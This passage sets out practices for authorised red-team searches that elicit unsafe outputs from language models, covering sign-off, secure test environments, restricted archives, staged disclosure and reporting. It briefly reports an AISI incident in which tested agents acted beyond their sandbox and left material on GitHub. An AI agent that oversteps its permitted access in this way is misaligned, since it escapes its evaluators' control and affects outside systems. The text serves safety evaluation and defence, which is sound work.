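All of these searches need authorisation from someone who can stop them. The authorisation should name the models, the kinds of harm, the people who may see the finds and the conditions for ending the search. Hajra and colleagues ask anyone who builds on their work to stay within authorised programmes and the target model's terms of use. If the target is an agent, the owner of every system it can reach must also agree.

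AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed about two months later, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during runs and redesigned evaluations. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, giving it few permissions and short-lived credentials, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

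Outside reviewers can scrutinise an archive even when access to it is restricted. In the AISI investigation, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group worked with redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

An evaluator can disclose a find in stages. The evaluator first tells the developer, and any other developer whose model fails on the same prompts, then allows time for repairs, retests the models and publishes. AISI told the software platform GitHub about the agents' activity before announcing the incident, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind. This procedure comes from software security, where a developer can often confirm that a bug is gone. Repairs to a language model usually make a rare output rarer without eliminating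 it, so the evaluator and developer need to agree on what counts as repaired, for example no unsafe responses in 10,000 fresh samples per prompt. If the weights are public, existing copies will still fail after the repair, so a working prompt may never be safe to publish.

The published report can leave out working prompts and harmful answers and still be useful. It should describe the search method and the kinds of harm tested, and report the success rates alongside the number of responses drawn, the sampling settings, the judge's measured errors and the total compute used. Other evaluators can then repeat the search on models they are authorised to test, and independent reviewers with access to the archive can check the original finds.
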